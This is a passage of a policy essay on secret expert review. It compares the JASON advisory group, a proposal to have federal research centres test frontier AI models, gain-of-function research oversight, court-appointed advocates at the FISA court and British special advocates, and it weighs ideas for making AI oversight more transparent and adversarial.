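In 2002 DARPA, which then handled JASON's contract, told the group to accept three new members. JASON replied that they didn't meet its standards. DARPA threatened to withdraw its funding, which was nearly half of the group's budget, and JASON gave up the money. The Nautilus Institute puts the Pentagon's share at $1.5 million a year and the share from the Energy Department and other agencies at $2.25 million. That June, the Pentagon office above DARPA gave JASON a new contract.

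Finkbeiner concludes that a government wanting honest advice needs an adviser "independent enough to divorce you". The story partly supports her. JASON could safely refuse because it had other customers and someone more senior in the Pentagon wanted to keep it.

The same Pentagon office tried to drop JASON in 2019. In late March, days before JASON's contract expired, the office cancelled the competition for a new contract and offered to pay for a single study. Other agencies would have lost their means of ordering studies, and a person familiar with the programme told Defense One that JASON couldn't run on one study. The Pentagon said the change made "economic sense". Inside Defense reported that the programme had cost about $35 million over five years, a tiny sum by Pentagon standards.

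A commentary in Defense News made a more serious argument for letting JASON go. It said that JASON had been a novel idea in the 1960s, but that the Pentagon could now turn to the national academies, the think tank RAND, MITRE and others, and that JASON was still free to bid for work. The argument is fair on expertise but weaker on independence, because few of the alternatives combine clearances, speed and a membership that the customer can't influence.

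The NNSA took over the contract in April 2019 and later extended it, according to Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends JASONs Contract for One Year*. Members of Congress from both parties protested, and Congress then directed the Pentagon to use JASON "on an ongoing basis". The Pentagon then requested no money for the group, so the House added $3 million. By December 2020, the Federation of American Scientists expected a period of relative stability for JASON.

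JASON was still working through MITRE in 2026, and Congress still trusted it enough to name it in the order for the plutonium study. But the NNSA, which had rescued the group in 2019, also blacked out its findings, so an agency can value honest advice and still not want anybody else to read it.

### What self-selection protects and what it costs

JASON picks its own members, so no official can fill it with allies. In its 2020 article, the Federation of American Scientists contrasted this with the Defense Business Board, where the Trump administration had appointed political allies. Seck (2026), in *Hegseth to chair Pentagon’s new Homeland Defense advisory board*, reports that the defence secretary will chair the Pentagon's new advisory board himself. Outsiders therefore have little reason to treat that board's advice as a check on him.

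JASON chooses its own members, but the agency that commissions a study still chooses the question and can stop members from publishing the report. Mello complained that, for the earlier study, the Energy Department hadn't asked which of its projects were essential or whether they were worth the money. The 1967 report on nuclear weapons suggests that members can sometimes push for a question of their own, but they still had to write the answer in secret.

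The public has no say in who joins JASON. Its members are mostly distinguished academics, and only 10% were women in 2011. Most people have never heard of the group, and POGO reported in 2019 that only the chair and vice-chair publicly acknowledged being members. If JASON gradually filled with people who thought alike or had the same friends in the weapons laboratories, outsiders would struggle to notice. Sagar's worry about the capture of secret panels applies here too, though the members themselves would probably be responsible.

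JASON only advises and officials are free to ignore it, so it doesn't need the same right to decide as a regulator does. But its reports influence Congress, which has sometimes refused to renew funding for a nuclear programme until JASON has reviewed it. People affected by such decisions could reasonably ask who the reviewers were. The 1995 summary named them, and critics on both sides used that information, but the 2026 plutonium summary names no authors.

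### Using research centres to test AI

Under the classified federal framework for AI, the NSA helps write the test for frontier models and its director decides which models meet the threshold. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026), Mingyan Liu proposed separating some of this work by having federally funded research and development centres run the tests. These centres are nonprofit or university-run institutions that work mainly for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

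The full memo, which also appears with the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, sets out the procedure:

1. The agencies named in the executive order write the classified benchmark, as they do now.
2. A developer volunteers a model, and the Pentagon assigns it to a research centre.
3. The centre tests the model on isolated computers and keeps complete logs.
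4. It sends the Pentagon a classified report saying whether the model exceeds each threshold, falls short of it or can't be placed.
5. The director of the NSA reads the report and makes the final decision.

Liu takes the idea from the way the government approves cloud services, where independent assessors examine a service and an agency then decides whether to accept the risk. She argues that the centres have no stake in the result, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work and AI developers can't pay them. They already have secure buildings and cleared staff.

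The centres resemble JASON in having clearances and no commercial interest in the answer, but they work quite differently.

| | JASON | Research centres under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | About 40 academics, mainly in summer | Permanent staff |
| Who chooses them | JASON's own managers | The institution that runs the centre |
| Who pays | Several agencies, study by study | The Pentagon |
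| Amount of work | 12 to 15 reports a year | 15 to 30 model evaluations a year at first |
| Cost | About $7 million a year | $30–75 million in the first year, then $20–50 million a year |
| Who gets the report | The agency that ordered it | The Pentagon and the NSA |

Permanent staff are the better choice for testing models. The government has a model for up to 30 days, and a developer planning a November release can't wait for professors to finish teaching for the term.

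The weak point is the claim that the centres have no stake. They may be independent of AI developers, but the Pentagon would assign and pay for the tests, and the NSA is part of the Pentagon. One of the four centres that Liu names, at the Institute for Defense Analyses, works for the NSA itself. A contractor that depends on the same department is a fairly weak check against the NSA misjudging a model or favouring a company. JASON survived its refusal of DARPA's nominees partly because it had other customers, and a centre with one main sponsor would find it harder to refuse that sponsor.

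Liu concedes that the centres are "not perfectly insulated" but argues that they would still be an improvement. She is probably right, because a director who wanted to ignore a test result would have to overrule a written report. But the report would be classified and the proposal includes no public summary, so outsiders would be no better able to tell whether a decision was careful or just convenient. The government could publish the number of models tested each year and how often the director departed from the centre's findings without helping an attacker. Liu does want more openness about the trusted partners who get models early, and recommends that the federal standards institute publish the criteria for choosing them after public comment.

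JASON itself would be better suited to checking the benchmark. Whether a test measures a model's ability to break into a network is a specific technical question, and JASON wouldn't need to answer it again for every model. If the agency agreed in advance, JASON could also publish a short account of its reasoning, as it did in 1995.

### Finding experts without a stake in the labs

Either arrangement needs people who understand frontier models and don't stand to gain from them. Liu estimates that the centres would need the equivalent of 38 to 58 full-time staff, which is more than METR has on its technical staff. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, says in *U.S. Secures Early Access to Frontier AI Models Amid Cybersecurity Alarms* that government agencies often lack the computing power and technical staff that big technology companies have.

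Research centres can offer better pay than government offices. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* argues that a new centre could recruit from the same pool as industry. That would help the centre hire skilled staff but could make it less independent, because they may own shares in an AI company or hope to return to one. The centre could require staff to sell their shares and wait before taking a job at a company they had tested, though each rule would put off some applicants.

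University professors are the obvious alternative, and some will work for much less than they could earn elsewhere. In 2004 the government paid JASON members $850 a day, when they could have made ten times as much consulting for industry. But many AI professors also consult for the labs, take research money from them or rely on them for access to models. Requiring clearances shrinks the pool further, since they are generally open only to American citizens and much of the country's AI research depends on foreigners. Clearances are also slow to get. Peck (2026), in *The Pentagon’s research infrastructure is ‘deteriorating,’ study finds*, reports that a backlog is already holding up the Pentagon's own research.

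Nuclear weapons posed a similar problem, because almost everyone who had designed a warhead had worked for the weapons laboratories. The panel for the 1995 study included four such people and ten others, all publicly named. An AI panel could include and name former AI lab employees, and also list their shareholdings. There are probably enough suitable people for a part-time group of 40 to review the government's methods, but staffing 30 evaluations a year with people who have no ties to the labs looks much harder.

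## Confidential review of dangerous pathogen research

Some biologists deliberately make viruses more dangerous, usually to learn how a natural virus might change. This is often called gain-of-function research. In the United States, experts review much of it in private, because a full account of an experiment could help somebody repeat it. But officials have sometimes also withheld the reviewers' names and reasoning, neither of which would help anyone make a virus.

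### Two papers on bird flu

In the autumn of 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government, reviewed two unpublished papers on H5N1 bird flu. H5N1 rarely infects people but kills many of those it does infect, and until then scientists hadn't known whether it could evolve to spread between mammals. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin had each found mutations that let the virus pass through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use as a stand-in for people. Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

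In December the board advised publishing the general findings but leaving out details that would let somebody recreate the viruses. But health officials in countries with H5N1 might need to know the mutations to recognise a dangerous strain, and there was no secure way to send the details only to people with a good reason to have them. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) still called for one the following March.

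By then the board had changed its advice. The authors had presented unpublished data at a World Health Organization meeting in February and revised their papers. The board met in closed session on 29 and 30 March to discuss the new versions with them. It also heard from flu experts, journal editors and security specialists, and received a classified briefing and unpublished data on the virus in the wild. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some changes.

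The majority now thought the papers wouldn't help anyone misuse the virus in the near term, because the mutations didn't seem to make it both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. Fouchier said his revised paper made clear that the airborne viruses hadn't killed the ferrets, according to CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal*. The majority also thought knowing the mutations could help people watch for dangerous strains. Kawaoka told reporters that this had influenced the board, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. Some members worried that other countries would be less willing to cooperate if the United States seemed to be censoring useful health information.

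The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would directly help somebody misuse the virus. Unlike the majority, they believed the modified virus was about as harmful as the original. They also expected less benefit from the paper, since natural viruses might evolve along another route and health officials weren't equipped to spot a highly transmissible flu before it spread.

The public couldn't read the papers at this stage or hear the classified briefing, and the report doesn't name the members who cast the six votes. But outsiders could follow the dispute fairly well. The board's membership was public, and the board had explained its first advice in a January article in *Science*, which the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Appendix B* (2013) lists among the official statements on the case. The March report gave the reasons on both sides. Both papers were published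 within three months, so other virologists could judge which side had read them correctly.

Publishing the reasons didn't settle whether the closed meeting had been fair. In a letter that leaked in April, board member Michael Osterholm complained that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to get the result they wanted. Outsiders had no transcript they could use to check his claim.

### A committee without names

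In October 2014 the US government paused funding for some gain-of-function experiments. It lifted the pause in 2017 and introduced a framework for what it called enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. ASPR's *Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight Framework*, a page from the preparedness office of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), describes these as germs that could cause a pandemic and that somebody has made more harmful to people or better at spreading between them. If a funding agency thought a proposal was likely to involve one, it referred the proposal to an HHS committee.

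The timing was better than in 2011, because the committee could object before anybody did the experiment. But the public learned much less. HHS didn't publish the committee members' names or reasoning, or announce the first approvals. The public found out about them in February 2019, when *Science* reported that the government had approved bird flu experiments by two groups, one in the United States and one in the Netherlands.

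Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, and Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, objected in the *Washington Post* later that month. They doubted that anyone should do the experiments at all, because an accident could start a pandemic. They also objected to the secrecy, for a reason that even a supporter of the research could share. They argued that if the public bears the risk of an experiment, it should be able to see how the government weighed that risk and judge whether the review was rigorous, which closed deliberations made impossible.

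### The case for anonymous reviewers

HHS said it couldn't release the reviews because they contained confidential information from grant applications. This is a good reason to protect an unfunded proposal, since a rival could steal the ideas in it. The reason is weaker once a project is funded, because the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the part of HHS that pays for most of this research, then publishes a description of the project.

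Officials also wanted reviewers to be candid. People may be less willing to criticise a powerful colleague's work if he can find out who said what. That is a reason to withhold transcripts, but not the reviewers' names. NIH publishes the membership of its ordinary grant panels without revealing who wrote which criticism, and applicants don't generally complain that the reviews are too lenient.

The better argument for anonymity is that named reviewers could face pressure or threats. This risk grew during the Covid-19 pandemic, when many scientists who spoke publicly received threats. But outsiders can't check anonymous reviewers for conflicts of interest. That concern was reasonable here because the committee belonged to the department that funded the research.

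HHS could have compromised by publishing the members' fields, employers and financial interests, or by naming them once they had left the committee. In a field this small, an employer and a speciality might be enough to identify someone. Naming members later would therefore protect them better, but it would be less useful to anyone who wanted to challenge a decision before the experiment began.

NIH has since accepted more openness in local reviews. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, notes that in June 2025 NIH was to start posting the membership of the biosafety committees that oversee research at universities and other institutions. NIH also expects institutions to publish the committees' minutes. A national committee that handles only the most controversial experiments would attract more hostility, but the local rule makes it hard to argue that reviewers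 of dangerous biology must always be anonymous.

### Four projects and two refusals

HHS later published a short account of the committee's work. ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework* lists four projects:

| Referred | Project | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Airborne transmission of H7N9 bird flu | Accepted with changes; money released in 2019 |
| 2018 | Transmission of bird flu viruses between mammals | Accepted with changes; money released in 2019 |
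| 2019 | Influenza research and surveillance centres | Enhanced-pathogen work refused; NIH funded the rest |
| 2024 | Not published | Enhanced-pathogen work refused; no part funded |

The two refusals are the best evidence that the committee exercised independent judgment. When the *Science* story appeared, the public knew only about approvals, which a captured committee would also have given. HHS could have announced a refusal without describing the virus involved.

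The account gives the committee's conclusions but very little of its reasoning. It says there was no feasible and equally effective way to answer the question at lower risk for the two approved projects, but not which alternatives the committee considered. It also says the committee recommended changes to reduce the risks and increase the benefits, but not what the changes were. A reader who doubted the decision in 2019 would find nothing specific in the account to dispute.

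Four projects is also a small number for a framework that began in 2017. The committee saw only the proposals that funding agencies referred to it, and the agencies had to judge what a proposal was "reasonably anticipated" to produce. The Government Accountability Office examined the framework in 2023 and recommended that HHS give the agencies a clearer standard. The published tally doesn't show how many borderline proposals the agencies decided not to refer.

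### Suspicion after Covid-19

One of those decisions became notorious during the pandemic. NIH had helped pay for experiments in Wuhan, China, that altered bat viruses distantly related to the one that causes Covid-19. The committee never reviewed the experiments. In 2021 NIH told Congress that officials had looked at the work before funding it and decided it fell outside the framework, because nobody had shown that these bat viruses infected people.

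People still disagree about whether the pandemic started with infected animals or in a laboratory, but settling that question wouldn't show whether the American review system worked. Officials could have been wrong not to refer the Wuhan project even if the virus came from animals. A laboratory origin wouldn't prove that the American-funded experiments were responsible, or that the committee had been careless with the projects it did see.

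The suspicion made many more people want to check the decision, but they had little information to check it with. NIH gave its explanation years later, when it was under attack and had an obvious interest in defending itself. A paragraph explaining the decision when it was made would have been more believable, because nobody could have written it with the pandemic in mind. It might not have changed many minds, but critics could at least have argued about whether the reasoning was sound instead of what officials were hiding.

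It's hard to say how much trust the committee itself lost, since most people had never heard of it. The effect on policy is clearer. *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a *Science* article reposted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, attributes the next set of rules to the pandemic and concern about the work in Wuhan.

### From wider review to a ban

In February 2022, the government asked the NSABB to re-examine the rules (NSABB, 2023). The board recommended covering more pathogens, ending the automatic exemptions for vaccine development and disease surveillance, and telling the public more about the reviews.

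In May 2024, the White House announced a new policy that required special review for more experiments. Lipsitch gave it an A minus because he found it clearer than the old guidance, but he was disappointed that the government still wouldn't give the public detailed information about the risky research it evaluated (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024).

On 5 May 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" and told officials to revise or replace the policy. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), bans federal funding for seven kinds of experiment that could seriously harm society, including those that make a pathogen spread more easily or help it resist treatment. A new review body examines any proposal that might fall into one of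 these categories and advises the funding agency.

The policy requires the body to publish its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. The body must also report its recommendations to the public every year, leaving out material that would endanger security or reveal confidential business information. But the policy doesn't require the annual report to include the reasons for the recommendations or whether the agencies followed them. The agencies send their own annual reports on the reviewed research to White House officials.

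The policy calls the body an "independent third-party" reviewer, although the funding agencies set it up and its members include government officials. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya has written that agencies will no longer be able to grade their own homework, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. However, the agencies may still be able to choose the reviewers.

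Scientists also disagree about the ban itself. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, said the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. Other specialists fear that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for future outbreaks (Infection Control Today, 2026, *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy*). Because the rules are so vague, researchers will learn what the categories mean from the body's early decisions, so they need its reasons too.

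In late November 2026, Harvard Medical School was still telling its researchers to watch for NIH's instructions on applying the policy. The review body was due by late October, but the government doesn't appear to have published a list of members. Work that NIH had already flagged remained on hold. According to the *Science* report, 40 projects were paused, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and usually responds to antibiotics. A short public explanation would help if those projects pose a danger that isn't obvious, and if they don't, the secrecy is hiding a mistake.

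In ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, HHS says the policy will "restore public trust". O'Neill would say the body first has to deserve trust, and it has no track record yet.

### Publishing the reasons without the recipe

The 2017 framework withheld much more than dangerous biology. The table compares it with the 2012 review and with what the 2026 policy promises.

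| | H5N1 review, 2012 | 2017 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' names | Public | Withheld | Must be public |
| Result | Public almost immediately | First known through the press; official tally later | Annual report on recommendations |
| Reasons | Majority and minority views published | A few sentences on the approved projects | No explicit duty to publish |
| Dangerous detail | Withheld until the board changed its advice | Withheld | Withheld |

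The government can decide on each row separately. A useful explanation would cover what question an experiment is meant to answer, why a safer one wouldn't do, what could go wrong and what precautions the reviewers required. It could also include any dissent, and it wouldn't need to list mutations or describe a laboratory method.

Sometimes the reason for a decision is sensitive. If reviewers reject a proposal because a particular change would make a virus resist a vaccine, publishing that reason would show an attacker where to start. But the reviewers could still say that the expected benefit didn't justify the risk of defeating an existing treatment. The 2012 report similarly said that the mutations didn't seem to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and airborne, which was the central point in dispute. The government could separate what is publishable from what is sensitive in its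 withheld framework for testing AI in the same way.

HHS could build on reporting it already does. A more recent GAO report found that the department tells other federal officials how many projects involve certain higher-risk pathogens, what the risks are and how researchers are reducing them. It doesn't report this more widely.

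## Outside advocates in secret courts

The six scientists who opposed publishing Fouchier's bird flu paper sat on the review board, so they could argue their case in its closed meetings. In the secret court that approves American spying, the government is usually the only party that argues. Since 2015 the court has been able to invite an outsider to argue against the government. British courts use similar advocates, but each one represents a particular person who can't see the evidence.

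### What the surveillance court decides

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978, after the Senate's Church Committee exposed decades of abuses by intelligence agencies. ODNI, the office that coordinates those agencies, says in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) that the court has 11 federal judges chosen by the Chief Justice. They rule on requests to wiretap or search people for foreign intelligence. The government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, such as a spy, and is connected to the phone line or building in question. Three other judges hear appeals.

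Under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the court also approved whole programmes that let agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies without a separate order for each target. The judges checked the rules for choosing targets and searching the data, usually once a year. ODNI's estimate for 2025 is 349,823 targets. The agencies also pick up messages between those targets and Americans.

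The court hears only the government because a target who knew about a wiretap would stop using the phone. Police also get ordinary search warrants without the suspect present, but the suspect usually finds out about the search and can challenge it later. Most FISA targets never find out. The Department of Justice (2026) says electronic surveillance orders targeted between 500 and 999 people in 2025. ODNI counted six criminal proceedings that year in which the government gave notice that it meant to use certain FISA information. Even those defendants normally don't get to read the application.

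Hearing one side can also leave bad legal arguments unchallenged. From 2006 the court repeatedly let the NSA collect records of most Americans' phone calls. No judge wrote a full legal justification until August 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked one of the orders. In May 2015 a federal appeals court that had heard both sides ruled that the law didn't authorise the programme.

### How to read the approval figures

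The court has a reputation as a rubber stamp. The Washington Times (2018) reported that it had rejected only 21 applications in the roughly 40 years before 2017. But the government normally sends the court a draft at least a week before it wants a decision. If a judge objects, the government can change or drop the draft, and a count of final applications doesn't record either response.

The Department of Justice's letter for 2025 gives both kinds of count. The court approved all 250 final applications that included electronic surveillance, and modified eight of the orders. The courts' own count starts from the drafts and covers 257 requests for surveillance or physical searches. The court granted 157 of these (about 61%) unchanged, modified 82, partly denied 15 and refused three.

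The courts' figures for earlier years come from the *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*, which the 2015 reform law requires the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts to produce.

| Year | Applications | Granted unchanged | Modified | Partly denied | Denied | Advocate appointments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 (from 8 June) | 1,010 | 836 | 169 | Counted as modified | 5 | 4 |
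| 2016 | 1,752 | 1,378 | 339 | 26 | 9 | 1 |
| 2017 | 1,614 | 1,147 | 391 | 50 | 26 | 0 |
| 2018 | 1,318 | 985 | 261 | 42 | 30 | 9 |
| 2019 | 1,010 | 688 | 264 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| 2020 | 579 | 404 | 138 | 24 | 13 | 3 |
| 2021 | 456 | 318 | 113 | 20 | 4 | 7 |
| 2022 | 358 | 249 | 87 | 16 | 7 | 4 |
| 2023 | 363 | 270 | 78 | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| 2024 | 352 | 267 | 72 | 15 | 0 | 7 |

"Modified" can mean that the judge shortened the surveillance, changed the description of the target, or only asked for an extra report. The figures also leave out cases where the judge's questions made the government add facts to its application but the order stayed the same. They therefore show that the court pushes back fairly often, but not how substantial its objections are.

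The share of requests for surveillance and physical searches that the court changed or refused rose from about 26% in 2024 to 39% in 2025, but these figures don't show why. The judges may have become stricter, or the applications may have got worse.

Publishing the full reports lets readers catch mistakes. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2019) wrote in its letter to Congress that the court had granted 1,318 applications without changes in 2018. That was the total number of applications, and the attached report gave the correct figure, 985.

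### What the Inspector General found in the files

A judge can question only what the government includes in the application. In 2016 and 2017 the court approved four successive orders to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. In December 2019 the Justice Department's Inspector General, Michael Horowitz, reported 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications, seven in the first application and ten more in the renewals.

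For example, the FBI hadn't told the court that Page had been an approved contact of another agency and had given it information about his dealings with Russian intelligence officers. An FBI lawyer later pleaded guilty to altering an email to say that Page was "not a source". The Justice Department conceded that the last two orders had lacked a sufficient basis. Horowitz found no documents or testimony showing that political bias had influenced the decision to seek the surveillance, but thought the FBI's explanations for the errors were unsatisfactory.

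Horowitz then checked whether the Page case was unusual. The FBI is supposed to keep a file with evidence for every factual statement in an application. In March 2020 he reported on a sample of 29 applications from eight field offices. The FBI couldn't find the file for four of them, and all of the other 25 contained apparent errors or statements that the file didn't properly support. Those 25 averaged about 20 such problems each, and the worst had about 65.

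Most of these problems were minor. The FBI and the Justice Department reviewed the 29 applications themselves and counted about 200 errors. They considered only a few of them material and said that none had undermined the court's finding of probable cause. This is somewhat reassuring, but the same two bodies had written the applications. In 2021 Horowitz reported that files were missing or incomplete for about 180 of more than 7,000 applications.

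The judges had no practical way to notice most of this. Horowitz's team found the problems by comparing the applications with the FBI's files, which the court doesn't normally see. An advocate who read only the application would probably have missed them too, though a sceptical one might have asked whether Page had ever worked with another agency.

### The advocates that Congress added

Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act in 2015 in response to the Snowden leaks. The act required the presiding judges of the surveillance court and its appeals court to choose a panel of at least five amici curiae, or friends of the court, who could get security clearances. Most are lawyers, and a few are technical experts. ODNI describes their job as making legal arguments for privacy and civil liberties, providing technical information, or giving the court other help it needs.

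The court must appoint an outside advocate when an application raises a new or significant legal question, unless it finds that doing so wouldn't be appropriate. It may appoint one in any other case. The advocate can read the application, earlier rulings and whatever else the court considers relevant. Advocates can't appeal if they lose, although the government can appeal when the court turns it down. The court can also send a legal question to the appeals court.

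The court rarely appoints outside advocates. Between June 2015 and the end of 2024, it received about 8,800 applications and made 37 appointments. These covered fewer than 37 cases, because two advocates in one case count as two appointments, and so does one advocate who takes part in both the original case and the appeal. The appointments went to 15 people, one of whom, Amy Jeffress, appears in six of the ten annual reports. Experience helps in such an obscure area of law, but an advocate who hopes to be appointed again has a reason to avoid annoying the judges.

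The court decides for itself whether a question is new enough to need an advocate. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, it found five times in the first seven months that a mandatory appointment wasn't appropriate, although in three of those cases it appointed someone under its general power. ODNI's *Release of Three Opinions Issued by the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court* explains that one reason the court gave, in a June 2015 opinion, was that the law had just passed and there was no panel yet. The court has recorded only one such finding since those first seven months, in 2022.

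The possibility of an advocate sometimes affects a case even when none is appointed. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts reported that in 2017 the court told the government three times that it was considering appointing one, and each time the government dropped the application or rewrote it to avoid the new legal question. The same thing happened four more times by the end of 2020. This may have stopped some weak legal arguments, but it also kept the court from giving answers that the public might later have read.

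No advocate took part in the Page case because the applications had factual errors but raised no new point of law. After the Inspector General's report, the court appointed David Kris, a former Justice Department official, to assess the FBI's plans for preventing more errors. He told the court the plans were insufficient. Some Republicans had objected to his appointment because he had publicly defended the FBI over the Page applications. His advice was tougher on the FBI than they had expected, but the episode shows that an advocate has to be seen as independent even by people who would have chosen someone else.

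In May 2020 the Senate voted 77 to 19 for an amendment to strengthen the advocates' role. It would have encouraged the court to appoint them in sensitive cases, such as those involving political candidates or the press, and let them ask for a review of a decision. The bill it was attached to never became law.

### The advocates who changed the FBI's searches

The best published example of an advocate's influence is a 2018 case about section 702. Congress had just required agencies to record each search of the collected messages that used an American's name or other identifier. The FBI proposed to record all its searches without marking which ones concerned Americans. The court appointed outside advocates, who argued that this would break the law. They also said FBI staff should write down why they expected a search about an American to produce foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

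In October 2018 Judge James Boasberg agreed that the FBI had to mark the searches. He also found its procedures inadequate under both the statute and the Constitution, because staff had so often searched improperly. The FBI had once run searches on more than 70,000 identifiers linked to people with access to its buildings and systems, against its lawyers' advice. Boasberg thought the written explanations the advocates had suggested would largely solve the problem.

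The government appealed and lost on the record-keeping point in July 2019. The appeals court said it didn't need to decide the rest, but the FBI adopted the written explanations as well. That October, a year after Boasberg's decision, the government published redacted versions of the rulings, which let outsiders see what the advocates had argued and where the judge had agreed with them.

The requirement to explain searches has lasted, and Congress wrote a version of it into law in 2024. The FBI's searches about Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Several other reforms happened in the same period, so the advocates deserve only part of the credit.

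### The 2024 reforms and the lapse in 2026

In April 2024 Congress extended section 702 for two years and made several changes to how the court works:

- The court must appoint an advocate for its reviews of section 702 programmes, unless it finds that this would be inappropriate or likely to cause undue delay.
- It must appoint lawyers to review ordinary surveillance applications.
- The government must certify that an application is accurate and complete, and include any information it knows of that might help the target.
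- Officials have 180 days to review significant court opinions for release.
- Certain members of Congress and their staff may attend the court's proceedings.

The third change responds most directly to the Page case, though it still relies on the FBI to look for evidence against its own application. The first change had an effect almost immediately. The courts made seven appointments in 2024, up from none in 2023, and the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts recorded no findings that an advocate would be inappropriate or too slow.

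The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* gives 20 April 2026 as Section 702's new expiry date. When that date came, a bipartisan group of lawmakers held out for a rule requiring the FBI to get a warrant before looking at Americans' messages. Congress extended the deadline by ten days, Guariglia (2026) reported in *Keep Pushing* for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. It later moved the deadline to 12 June. By then Democrats also opposed an extension because Trump had chosen Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). The House voted down an extension on 11 June, and the law lapsed the next day.

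The surveillance continued anyway, because the court had approved another year of it in March and the law lets existing approvals run until they expire. The court's order is secret. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee, one from each party, asked the government to release it within 15 days. The government hadn't done so by early December. So while Congress has been arguing over whether to bring the programme back, the public has been unable to read the latest ruling on it or anything an advocate may have said about it.

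In November intelligence officials asked Congress to restore section 702, and its supporters hoped to add it to the annual defence bill. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, objected that this would restore it before the arrival of a new Democratic majority that was likely to reform it. The question was still open on 18 November. The general rule on appointing advocates survived the lapse, but the 2024 rule will have little to apply to unless Congress restores the programme.

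### British special advocates

In Britain, a special advocate is a lawyer with a security clearance who represents a person's interests in the closed part of a case. Parliament introduced them in 1997 for immigration cases involving national security, after the European Court of Human Rights criticised the old system, in which a panel advised the Home Secretary in private. The Attorney General, who is a member of the government, appoints them.

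The special advocate sees the secret evidence and can challenge it or argue that more of it should be public. But after reading it, the advocate can't discuss the case with the person concerned or their ordinary lawyers without the court's permission. The government hears about any request for permission and can object, and the request may reveal the advocate's plans. For example, if the secret evidence places a man at a meeting in Leeds on a certain day, the advocate can't, without permission, ask him where he was, even though he may have been in hospital.

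The European Court considered this problem in *A and Others v United Kingdom* (2009), a case about foreign terrorism suspects detained without trial. The judges said a special advocate could make up for secrecy only if the detainee knew enough about the allegations to give useful instructions. Four of the men hadn't known enough. One of them knew the government was relying on large sums passing through his bank account, but not what evidence linked the money to terrorism.

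Later that year Britain's highest court applied the same rule to control orders, which restricted suspects' movements and contacts. The government could keep its sources and documents secret, but it had to disclose the gist of its case or give up the order. In 2011 the Supreme Court decided that the rule didn't cover every secret hearing. It held that an immigration officer who sued for discrimination after losing his security clearance wasn't entitled to the same disclosure, partly because his liberty wasn't at stake.

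Special advocates have been some of the system's strongest critics. In 2011 most of them signed a response to a government plan to allow secret evidence in more civil cases, calling such hearings "inherently unfair". They complained that they couldn't take proper instructions, had no practical way to call their own expert witnesses and often got material late. Parliament extended the system anyway in 2013. The advocates have sometimes got evidence disclosed or undermined the government's case, but they worried that their presence would make a hearing look fairer than it was.

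### An advocate for AI oversight

None of the American, Californian, European or British arrangements for overseeing AI includes an adversarial advocate, and nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for one modelled on these courts. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, comes closest. It suggests that regulators who read a developer's argument that a model is safe should also hear a "risk case" arguing that it isn't. This would give the developer an opponent, but it leaves open most of the rules an advocate would need in a classified process.

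A surveillance target or a detainee has an obvious interest in the outcome of a secret hearing, but an AI review has no accused person for an advocate to represent. The developer can usually speak for itself, and who else needs representation depends on the decision. If officials are about to conclude that a model isn't dangerous, the people it might harm need an advocate. If officials are choosing which companies get a model early, the companies they leave out need one. An advocate for "the public" would have to choose between these interests without being elected to do so. It would be simpler to have the advocate argue against whatever the officials are inclined to decide.

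The advocate's role could become a ritual. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups produced more original ideas when they faced a real dissenter than when somebody was only playing devil's advocate. So an agency should have several advocates with different views available, and somebody outside the agency should pick one who actually doubts the decision.

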